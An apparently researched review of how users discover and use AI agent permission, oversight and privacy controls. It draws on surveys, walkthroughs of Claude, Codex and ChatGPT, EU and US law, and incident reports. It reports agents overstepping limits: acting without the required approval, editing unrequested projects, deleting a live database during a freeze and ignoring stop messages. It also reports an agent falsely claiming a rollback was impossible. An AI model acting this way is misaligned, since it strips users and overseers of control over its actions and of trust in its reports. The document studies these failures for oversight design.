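Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% reported partial understanding and 0.9% reported none. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly. Respondents ticked a box, while interviewees usually talked about their agents for at least half an hour, which gives people more chance to notice what they can't explain. One interviewee said they understood what they could observe, such as the output, but not what happened underneath.

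At least 41 respondents claimed full understanding and also said they sometimes doubted agents' accounts of their own work. This can be reasonable, since someone who knows agents well may also know that they sometimes misreport their work, as Tang and colleagues found.

Most of these practitioners had found at least some oversight controls. About 74% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67% checked its logs or its reasoning trace, a running account of its steps. But 42.1% of the 107 said they sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. They had found the control but sometimes fell short at the "uses it in time" step.

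Other losses came from misunderstanding what a permission covers. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the entire workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. A log would probably record the refusals as a control that worked, without showing the interviewee's doubt.

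### Controls that practitioners wish for

Some of the controls that practitioners asked for resemble ones that already exist in at least some tools.

| Wanted | Who wanted it | What may already exist |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting record of what the agent did | 57.9% of the 107 | Activity logs, which OpenAI describes for Codex |
| Finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% | Standing rules, and limits on folders or commands |
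| A clearer view of what the agent accessed | 45.8% | File names in some prompts and logs, though perhaps no overview |
| A lasting view of which permissions are active | One interviewee | A line naming the current mode, which leaves out individual rules |

Users' requests for finer control seem the most likely to include settings that already existed but that they had not found. One respondent wanted to limit agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. An interviewee described already doing much the same by blocking the agent's access to certain directories and commands in advance.

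How common such cases are cannot be worked out from the published totals. Sixty of the 107 respondents wanted finer control, and 54 said they set limits before the agent starts, so at least seven did both. Those seven presumably wanted more than their current limits offer. The number of the 60 who do not set limits in advance could be anywhere from 6 to 53. Individual responses would narrow that range but not settle the question, because the researchers did not record which tool each respondent used. A person who asks for folder limits may have a tool without them, may have missed the setting, or may have tried it and found it too crude.

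A follow-up survey could ask respondents to name their tool and describe what they would do today to stop it from accessing a particular folder. The researchers could then check whether each method works in that tool.

### Knowing of the training opt-out, using it and succeeding

Chatbot companies often use conversations to train their models, and several let users opt out. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, and 76.5% were not sure. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so awareness may have changed since.

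Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, found that 28.9% of 211 UK users knew of the opt-out. Heavier use is unlikely to explain this higher figure, since the survey also included people who used chatbots only monthly. The wording of the question may partly explain it. Malki and colleagues listed privacy features and asked whether participants had known of them beforehand, so people with only a vague memory of a feature could have answered yes.

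Of Malki's 211 participants, 61 knew they could opt out, but only 15 (7.1% of the full sample) had done so. The paper reports that three quarters of those who knew of the option had not used it, which fits 46 of 61 people, although it prints 41. If everyone knew and opted out at the same rate as those 61, the share opting out would rise to about 25%. The real rise would probably be smaller, because people who already knew of the setting are likely to care more about it.

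Many people who don't opt out may not want to. About 74% of Malki's participants were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training models on their chats, so their choice not to opt out isn't under-use. But *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) summarises research on people who intend to protect sensitive information and don't know that they can opt out, which is under-use.

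People can also misjudge what the setting does. Malki and colleagues showed participants an invented settings screen, modelled on real products, and asked what the switch would do. Just over half correctly answered that opting out would stop future chats from training the model but would not remove patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would remove those patterns too. They might therefore share something sensitive, believing they could withdraw it later. The other 10% expected the company to keep using their data even if they opted out. In the earlier inequality, their q is close to zero, so making the switch more visible would give them little reason to use it.

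Neither survey involved observing people as they tried to opt out, so neither measured how often they succeed. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 US users how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after using a chatbot, a measure of intention. Frequent users rated themselves as more likely to do so. But in Malki's survey, weekly users were less likely than monthly users to have opted out. The countries and questions differ, and 15 opt-outs are too few for a firm comparison, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that users who intend to change their settings actually do.

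*Privy* (2026) studies a tool that helps people exercise privacy rights on ordinary websites. Participants first said whether they had heard of rights such as deleting their data or opting out of sharing, and then whether they had ever tried to use them. Each participant then attempted a task on a real site without the tool, such as opting out of data sharing on Amazon. The same sequence would suit studies of an agent's permission page or a chatbot's setting for training on user data.

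Users seem to find some permission controls more readily than others. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 23.6% of people who used chatbots at work had given one access to another program, such as office software, a calendar or email, compared with 15.6% for leisure use. Connecting a calendar helps with a task, while opting out of training does not, so Carroll and Rosson's account of people who just want to get on with their work would predict that users find connection controls more readily than opt-outs. Companies also have more reason to advertise connections.

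### Memories that users never asked for

ChatGPT can save details from one conversation to use in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that 4% of 2,050 saved memories followed an explicit request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. The first study searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", so it may have missed requests phrased differently.

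These records show that people rarely come across the memory feature by giving it a command, but they only cover what the system saved, not what users knew. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant was unsure whether a memory function existed, and another thought it was a way to upload documents. A third, an AI researcher, said they had not used it. A person can sincerely say this even when the tool has automatically saved many memories about them.

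Surveys can ask people to check their settings as they answer. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) includes a questionnaire that guides respondents to ChatGPT's memory page, has them count the entries, and then asks whether they had known of the feature. The count is more reliable than a recollection, but respondents answer the awareness question after they have seen the page. Asking that question first would at least remove the hint.

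### Handing the settings to an agent

Some people would prefer not to look for settings at all. For *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people whose privacy concerns spanned several apps and found that they relied on improvised manual methods. The researchers then showed 116 US participants storyboards of nine imagined AI agents for managing privacy. The three most popular agents all worked on information people had already shared and acted with partial or full autonomy. Participants said they trusted AI's accuracy more than their own efforts.

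This trust could be justified, since a person with thousands of old posts on several platforms will miss some and an agent might miss fewer. But the storyboards gave participants no way to judge the agent's accuracy. In one of the favourites, the agent periodically asks a fictional user, Peter, about his preferences and then adjusts what he has already shared. The last panel shows him fully aware of all his data. Participants never saw the agent make a mistake, such as hiding a post Peter wanted to keep or overlooking one he wanted gone.

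The rankings are also relative, so an 80% chance that participants prefer the top idea to the bottom one does not mean that 80% would install it. People who adopted such an agent would still need a log of its changes and a way to reverse them. But they would have turned to it because they found settings hard to manage, so they might be especially unlikely to look for those controls, and sensible delegation could then become over-trust.

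### Controls that irritate and controls that go unseen

McNutt, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Design of AI-powered Code Assistants for Notebooks*, interviewed 15 data scientists about mock-ups of coding assistants for notebooks, which are documents that mix code, text and charts. One participant warned that a very prominent feature could be "irritating", and another that a subtle one would be "undiscoverable". Only three participants knew that GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, has a menu for choosing among alternative suggestions. Some of the 15 may never have used Copilot, so three in 15 is not the share of Copilot users who find the menu.

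Participants disagreed about where to put the assistant. One liked a panel between blocks of code because it was easier to discover, while another preferred a side panel because it was easier to ignore. A third said they disabled any feature that tried to help them, after bad experiences with earlier ones. Two participants suggested showing potentially annoying information only on request, but McNutt and colleagues point out that this could make it nearly invisible.

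Berkun's exception for emergency features would allow a stop button to be somewhat irritating. But someone who disables every helpful feature may also disable a safety control that annoys them. A small button that is always in the same place might annoy such users less than a pop-up, though the interviews did not test this.

Users may want logs more now that the tools have changed. McNutt and colleagues also showed participants designs for recording how an assistant had produced its code. Most saw little value in them, and ten said they cared only about the quality of the result. Three years later, 57.9% of Salerno's respondents wanted a lasting record. Data scientists in 2023 saw each suggestion before accepting it, while an agent can run dozens of commands unwatched. The comparison is loose, because ticking a box for audit logs takes less conviction than defending a design in an interview.

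### What people can report about themselves

Interviews are good for uncovering users' reasons and beliefs, including false beliefs. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers went through participants' ChatGPT conversations with them and asked whether anything in the chats had worried them and what they had tried or considered doing about it. An advantage of these questions is that they don't name a control.

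Users' accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 33.6% of their respondents had become less careful. Users may also not keep to the limits they state. In the same survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but in Yan's simulated day, participants with "ask" rules approved 74% of the requests they received to read private messages. The gap might be smaller if both figures came from the same people doing real work.

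Nobody can report a control they have never heard of, and naming it in a question invites people to claim they knew. Researchers can estimate how many such claims are false by adding an invented setting to the list. Suppose that 29% say they know the real opt-out and 10% say they know the invented one. If people who don't know the real setting make the same false claim 10% of the time, true awareness k satisfies

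k + 0.10 × (1 − k) = 0.29

which gives k ≈ 0.21, or about 21%. The correction assumes that the invented name sounds as plausible as the real one.

### People missing from the samples

Salerno's respondents were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and just over half worked in Sweden or Brazil. Gumusel's team recruited participants through social media, friends and colleagues. McNutt interviewed 15 people, and Xu and Li interviewed 12. More than 70% of Malki's participants had a degree. People who volunteer for a study of permissions probably think about them more than most users do, so these samples may overstate how many users know about the controls.

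Grosse and Ebert came closest to surveying the general public. They first screened 3,270 UK adults whose age, gender and ethnicity nearly matched the population, though all belonged to an online survey panel. But they note that their survey missed people who use chatbots without realising it, for example inside a search engine. Surveys of people who say they use AI exclude these users, who have little reason to look for an AI setting.

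## Inspections of AI products and legal requirements

Researchers can get around the gaps in what users know about their settings by opening a product and trying the settings themselves.

### How a walkthrough works

Michael and Roesner inspected five agents using the walkthrough method, in which researchers work through an app as a new user would and record what they see. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through the menus for permission settings. They then granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account created for the study or to a folder on the computer. They gave the agent a task it should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email.

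They repeated the task in a fresh session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission, asked for the task again, and checked whether the menus showed the change. Testing the agent and checking the menus are both necessary, because a menu can list a permission as withdrawn while the agent still has it.

Agents don't behave identically every time, so a test that finds no fault is weaker evidence than a test that finds one. If an agent ignores a setting in a share f of runs, the chance of seeing no fault in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 10%, a researcher who does three runs would miss the fault 73% of the time, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

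Walkthroughs also show which settings people could find, but not how many users find them. The researchers were looking for permission settings and opened every menu they could, which few users do, so a setting they found might be one that hardly anybody else discovers. If they searched for a setting and couldn't find it, most users probably couldn't either.

### Five agents in May and June 2026

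The five agents came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Agent | Permission controls found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | A model sometimes approved actions marked "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Approval prompts, for example before deleting files | No way within the app to take back a folder permission |
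| Codex, on the desktop | Approval prompts, and an auto-review switch that is off by default | The switch applies to every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | An approval prompt for every action that needs permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | Users could neither approve nor deny its actions |

The Claude chatbot had the clearest mismatch between a control's label and its effect. Creating email drafts was set to "Needs approval", but Claude created one without asking. The browser's console, a technical log that most people never open, recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

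That inference is defensible, since they had asked for an email and a draft does little harm. But nothing in the label suggests that a model may answer in the user's place, and the only stricter setting was to block the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users would have had trouble noticing it on their own, because nothing on the screen showed that a prompt was missing.

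A warning in Cowork suggested that permission to delete files would end when the user began a new task. New tasks did start without it, but when the researchers reopened the old session from the app's history, it still had the permission. The only lasting remedies they found were using the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

Codex was more transparent, because its users could see whether auto-review was on and could switch it off at any time. But they could not turn it on for reading files and leave it off for sending messages.

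ChatGPT's permission controls differed between its two modes. In chat mode, it needed the user's approval to act in Gmail. In agent mode, it could open Gmail in its remote browser, where the researchers found no permission policy to set. A safety check could also stop ChatGPT from doing what the user asked. ChatGPT refused to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, even though the researchers had asked for that exact text.

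Because all five products are closed-source, the researchers could only judge them by their outward behaviour.

### What Anthropic has changed since

As of December 2026, Anthropic still used the same three labels for connectors, the links that let Claude work with services such as Gmail. Its guide also mentioned a separate way to make Claude ask before every use of a chosen connector tool. If that option works, it fills the gap between "Needs approval" and "Blocked". But someone who has selected "Needs approval" has little reason to look for another setting that makes Claude ask.

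The label's meaning may also depend on the permission mode. *Claude*, a note by the software firm makandra on giving the tool read-only access, warns that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when auto mode (Anthropic's auto-review) is on. A user could therefore set the label correctly, turn on auto mode for another reason, and lose the approval prompts.

Cowork now has two modes, "Manually approve" and "Automatically approve", and members of an organisation can switch between them during a session if the organisation's owner allows automatic approval. Anthropic's November guide for organisations does not mention a way to revoke a folder permission, so the researchers' finding may still hold, but someone would have to repeat the walkthrough to confirm it.

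Record-keeping has improved for employers. *Claude Cowork*, a security review from Syracuse University, quoted earlier advice from Anthropic not to use Cowork for regulated work if an organisation needed audit trails. By November, Anthropic said that organisations could export records of Cowork sessions through its Compliance API. Employers can use these records to investigate an incident, but the records don't make it easier for users to see what the agent has done.

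### The permission modes of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes for Claude Code in September 2026. In the terminal, users switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab, and a status bar shows the current mode. The table gives the number of key presses from a session that starts in auto mode.

| Mode | What runs without asking | How to reach it | Status bar |
|---|---|---|---|
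| Manual | Reading only | One press | "manual mode on" |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing, and common file commands in the working folder | Two presses | "accept edits on" |
| Plan | Reading, and commands the reviewing model approves | Three presses | "plan mode on" |
| Auto | Everything, subject to background checks | Already on | "auto mode on" |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance, with the rest refused | Only by an option when starting the program | "don't ask on" |
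| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Only if the user has enabled it beforehand | "bypass permissions on" |

Within a session, switching from auto to the more restrictive Manual mode takes one key press, while switching from Manual to auto takes three. But many approval prompts for shell commands offer a shortcut to auto with the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Users tired of prompts therefore see the option to switch to auto when it is most tempting, while users who grow uneasy in auto mode have to know about the key that switches back.

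Keeping the restrictive choice is harder, because the next terminal session starts in auto mode again unless the user edits a settings file. The setting for Manual mode is called "default" because Manual used to be the default, though newer versions also accept "manual". In the extension for the code editor VS Code, picking Manual from a menu also applies it to later conversations. The desktop app remembers the choice separately for each folder. Someone who chose Manual in VS Code could easily assume that the terminal would also start in Manual mode.

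The permissive mode has become much easier to reach in less than a year. When auto mode came out in March, developers had to start the program with a special option and then cycle to the mode, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. In August, auto mode became the default on individual and team plans. By late November, Anthropic had extended that default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law.

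New users get a notice the first time this default puts them in auto mode. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session, and after that the status bar is the main reminder. In VS Code, the notice stays until the user dismisses it, so people have a better chance of reading it.

### Labels and keys that can mislead

Some of Claude Code's labels are misleading. "Don't ask" sounds permissive, but it refuses anything the user has not approved in advance. Its status line shows the same double arrow as "bypass permissions on", which allows nearly everything. "Accept edits" covers deletions in the working folder as well as edits.

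The same key can also have two effects. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but when Claude Code is waiting for the user to respond to a finished plan, it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first. Carroll and Rosson's account of assimilation bias suggests that users will make mistakes here, since a user who has learned that the key changes modes will expect it to do so again.

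A display can also show the wrong permission mode. Users can follow a local session from a phone or browser, where a menu shows its mode. According to Anthropic, that menu does not update when a user switches to "bypass permissions" in the terminal, so someone checking from a phone could see "Manual" while the agent runs with almost no prompts.

The effect of standing rules also depends on the mode. In Claude Code, a "never" rule blocks its action in every mode. Very broad "allow" rules stop applying when the user enters auto mode and return when they leave it. In bypass mode, "allow" rules have no effect because the actions run anyway. This behavior is mostly protective, but users couldn't tell from their list of rules alone which ones are in force.

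What "allow" covers varies across Anthropic's other products. In the Chrome extension, "Allow this action" covers one action, and a separate option covers everything on a site. Anthropic says that when Claude wants to use someone's connectors in a shared channel, plain "Allow" starts the whole job in auto mode, and users who want closer control have to choose "Allow with review". A user who gets used to clicking "Allow" in one product can therefore grant much more in another. Anthropic also warns that when Claude operates the computer's screen directly, it does so without the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools.

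### Taking a permission back

Anthropic makes it fairly simple to revoke Claude's access to a connected service. The user opens the settings, goes to Connectors, finds the service and clicks "Disconnect", which Anthropic says ends access immediately. Disconnecting takes no longer than connecting, which has the added step of signing in to the service.

Limiting a connection's permissions takes more effort than approving the connection. According to makandra's instructions, approving a new connection grants full permissions. To keep the connection but stop Claude from changing anything, the user must open the settings, select the service and block its group of tools for writing and deleting. A user who never learns about these settings will keep the full permissions.

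Documentation can add to the confusion. Anthropic's FAQ describes most of its Google, Microsoft and Slack connectors as read-only, yet in the walkthrough Claude created a Gmail draft. The FAQ may describe an earlier version of the product, but a user who relied on it would see no need to restrict anything.

Anthropic says that when an organisation tightens Cowork's network access, the change applies only to new sessions. An owner who cuts off a website because an agent is misbehaving would also have to end the session already running.

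Other companies' products have similar problems. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents and found that options for revoking permissions were often missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found that agents could get wider access than users had authorised in the interface. For example, a user might approve one email search while the underlying connection allowed the agent to read the whole mailbox.

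Of the 21 permission systems from the research literature that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better.

### Privacy settings in chatbots

Inspections of chatbot privacy have often relied on documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, compared the privacy policies of six American AI developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Reading a policy can establish this default, but not how easily users can change it.

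TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had shown existing users new terms with a large "Accept" button and a much smaller switch, already on, that allowed training on their chats. Both were visible, but a person who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training.

Even with a full walkthrough, an inspector could not tell whether opting out of training works. An inspector who disconnects Gmail can confirm that it worked by asking the chatbot to read an email and seeing it fail. But the chatbot behaves the same after the inspector switches off training, and only someone with access to the company's systems could check whether the company had excluded the chats from training.

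### Controls reserved for administrators and builders

A product may have a control that the person using it cannot reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let somebody set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while working, and 14 accepted written rules. Only two let anyone narrow these boundaries again, one of them through an administrator policy.

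They counted no system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, although Anthropic's auto mode, released the month before, appears to do this. They may have defined the category too strictly to include it.

The review also recorded who could write the rules. Of 14 ways of writing them in production systems, only four were meant for end users, and two of those were only typed instructions. Wang, Li and Tian conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement and need a programmer's or administrator's privileges to use the stronger kinds. Their data weaken this conclusion slightly, because software enforces the other two methods for end users: a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and permission options in GitHub's Copilot. But people need to know command names to use either.

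Anthropic's business plans divide control between account owners and members. According to Anthropic, owners can stop a connector from writing to a service, and members cannot override the restriction. Owners can also remove auto mode from Claude Code, or just set the starting mode, which members can change. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a version of the desktop app that runs on other companies' cloud services, where users choose which folders to attach and administrators can limit the choice.

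An administrator's settings affect which controls members can find. If an owner forbids "Automatically approve" in Cowork, the mode disappears from members' menus. If the owner has not enabled lasting approvals for connector tools that can change data, Anthropic says, members still see "Allow for all tasks" greyed out, so they can at least tell that the setting exists. A member who reads about a hidden option in a help page could search for a long time and blame themselves for not finding it.

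Builders can overlook this difference in their own tools. In *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026), a designer audits Alicia, a personal agent he built and uses himself. Alicia had seemed open to correction because he could correct its memory, trace its sources and change its permissions. When he separated what a user could do from what only a builder could do, he found one control that users clearly had, a confirmation request before Alicia sent an email. This is one case with one user, but it suggests that inspectors should work from an ordinary account, as Michael and Roesner did.

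### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to override or reverse the system's output and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

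Most everyday agents fall outside this article. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, education or policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies folders would not normally count as high-risk, but the same agent might if a company used it to rank job applicants. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty does not apply to people who use an agent for private purposes.

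The requirements have also been delayed by an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

### Withdrawing consent and deceptive design

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a company relied on consent to train on chats, it could not lawfully collect that consent with one click and then require users to go through five menus to withdraw it. A switch that was already on would not count as consent either, because the regulation requires a clear affirmative act.

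Article 7(3) covers only personal data that a company processes on the basis of consent. A company may instead claim a legitimate interest in training on chats. Users then have a right to object under Article 21, and the company must explicitly bring that right to their attention, clearly and separately from other information. Access to a folder may rest on another legal basis, such as providing the service the user asked for. Cowork's lack of a control for revoking access therefore doesn't necessarily breach Article 7(3), even though granting access was far easier than taking it back.

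Rules on deceptive design cover how companies present choices. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. It applies only to online platforms, and many AI tools may not qualify. EU consumer law also forbids misleading commercial practices, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive ones. A setting labelled "Needs approval" that allowed some actions without approval could raise questions under these rules, though a regulator would have to consider whether the label misled people about something that mattered to them.

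California's privacy regulations come closest to limiting the number of steps a user must take. For the choices they cover, the path to the more privacy-protective option must not be longer or more difficult than the path to the less protective one. Whether a design complies also depends on its effect on users' choices, so a company can't defend it merely by saying that it meant no harm.

None of these laws requires that a particular share of users find a control. Under Article 14, an employer could probably rely on a stop button three menus deep if it trained the person assigned to oversight to reach it in time, while an untrained user of similar software might never see the button. The duty to announce a right to object goes further, but a company can meet it even if many people don't read the notice. Under California's test, low discovery rates could be evidence that an interface impairs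 choice. To get that evidence, a regulator would need to test whether ordinary users find the control, because a walkthrough by its own staff could only confirm that the control exists.

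## Incident reports

Inspectors usually test an agent's controls when nothing is at stake. Incident reports describe people who needed a control while an agent was deleting their data, or who found out too late what a control did.

### Counts from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for known agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against the original news reports. They excluded 255, just over half of them because the system did not count as an agent.

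Their definition is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 of the incidents, the person took part in every step, which the researchers call low autonomy. In the other 242, the agent led the work while the person delegated, approved or watched.

The researchers developed 12 types of failure from the reports and assigned each incident every type that fitted, so the counts overlap. To test the coding, two of them independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types. The coders agreed well on what the reports describe, but both could still be misled by errors in a news story.

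Five of the types concern the controls discussed here.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: the user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person does not restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
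| No effective repair: those affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility: the user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |

These are counts of published reports, not rates of failure. Users did not intervene in time in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of the low-autonomy ones. This doesn't mean that users fail to intervene in time in 22% of tasks, or even in 22% of failures, because a database deleted in seconds is more likely to be reported than a slow mistake that somebody catches. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in size. They also note that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the two groups differ in the age of the products.

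The counts also don't measure how often users failed to find a control, because "insufficient control" could mean that a tool had no pause button or that the user couldn't find the button. Telling these apart requires checking in each case whether a suitable control existed, whether the user knew of it and could reach it in time, and whether it worked.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the chat.

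OpenClaw then began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to her computer and ended the process there.

PC Gamer's headline called the incident a "rookie error". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has a short AI-generated summary that describes the agent as ignoring the director's commands. Neither description explains what command would have stopped OpenClaw.

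OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.2.24, a test version released right after the incident, list an expanded set of stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The additions include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the three phrases Yue had typed. OpenClaw had therefore probably passed those two to the model as ordinary conversation when she sent them. A later OpenClaw help page lists all three phrases under a heading that includes the words "it will not stop".

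Since the developers "expanded" the list, a shorter one must already have existed, and it probably included "stop" by itself. If so, Yue had a working stop control on her phone but didn't trigger it because her wording was slightly different. This would be a findability problem, like typing "undo" into a search box when the command is called "restore checkpoint". But her published posts don't mention a list of stop words, and the release notes don't establish that "stop" would have halted her run.

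The one restriction the developers kept is that a stop phrase must be the whole message. A message such as "Stop, that's my real inbox" would presumably go to the model as ordinary text instead of triggering the stop command. People in a hurry are unlikely to know this, and nothing in the chat window suggests it.

It's also unclear how much an earlier stop would have saved. If the agent deleted 200 emails at a steady rate over five minutes, a stop command that worked after the first minute would have saved 160. Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails and call it irreversible. However, a command in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover some.

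### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

SaaStr reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters and says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was therefore only a typed instruction, and Lemkin could not have found a better control in the menus. He had also misjudged what the agent could reach. SaaStr had assumed that the test and live versions of the app used separate databases, but they shared one.

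Replit did have an override, but the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He reported this at the time in posts that LatestLY reproduces. The claim was false, and SaaStr recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent over the guide, though he may not have seen the guide.

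SaaStr says that the agent could not consult Replit's internal documentation on backups. That makes an invented answer more likely than a deliberate lie, although several headlines called it a lie. Either way, a user who is told that the rollback cannot work has a reason to stop looking for it, while one who has never heard of it might still find it.

Accounts of the recovery differ in detail. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. In a statement quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described a "one-click restore" for the whole project, but SaaStr lists this feature among the improvements Replit made afterwards. An ordinary user might therefore have found the rollback harder to use in July than Masad's statement suggests.

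Replit also separated test databases from live ones and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed both, but doubted that the planning mode was a real freeze.

### Meta AI's public feed

In 2025, readers of the Discover feed in Meta's AI app came across other people's medical questions, legal worries and work problems. Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* reports that users pressed "share", saw a preview of the post and then published it. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the app as routing conversations into the feed, which makes it sound automatic.

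The people who posted these chats had therefore found and used a permission control, but Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that some seemed to think the button saved a chat privately. Mozilla's petition *Meta: Help Users Stop Accidentally Sharing Private AI Conversations* (2025) complained that the app lacked the sharing cues familiar from Meta's other apps.

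Meta maintained that users knew they were posting publicly. Most of the evidence against this is the content of the posts, such as medical details, which people rarely publish on purpose. It is fair to infer that many of the posts were accidental, but some people share such details deliberately or as a joke, and nobody has published a count of the accidental ones.

The app also let users remove what they had posted, and Gizmodo pointed readers to an option called "Delete all prompts". People who believed their chats were private had no reason to look for it.

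### ChatGPT's searchable chats

OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer of 2025. When ChatGPT users created a link to share a chat, they saw a checkbox marked "make this chat discoverable". In a less noticeable line below it, OpenAI explained that the chat could then appear in web searches, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*. PC Gamer suggested that people could mistake the box for a routine agreement to terms, or for a step needed to let a friend open the link.

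Nearly 4,500 of these chats appeared in Google search results. OpenAI first defended the wording as "sufficiently clear", then removed the option a day after the story broke. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed out that users had opted in twice, by choosing a chat to share and then by ticking the box (Windows Central, *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*). He conceded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

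A second opt-in protects people only if they learn something new from it. Someone who thinks the checkbox is part of sending a link to a friend will willingly complete both steps. Making the box larger would have led more people to tick it, so the remedy was to state more clearly who would see the chat, or to remove the box.

Judging how confusing the label was from the 4,500 chats would require knowing how many people saw the box. If each chat came from a different person, 90% of users ticked the box if 5,000 saw it, but fewer than one in a thousand did if five million saw it. OpenAI could have calculated the real share, though it would still include people who wanted their chats to be public.

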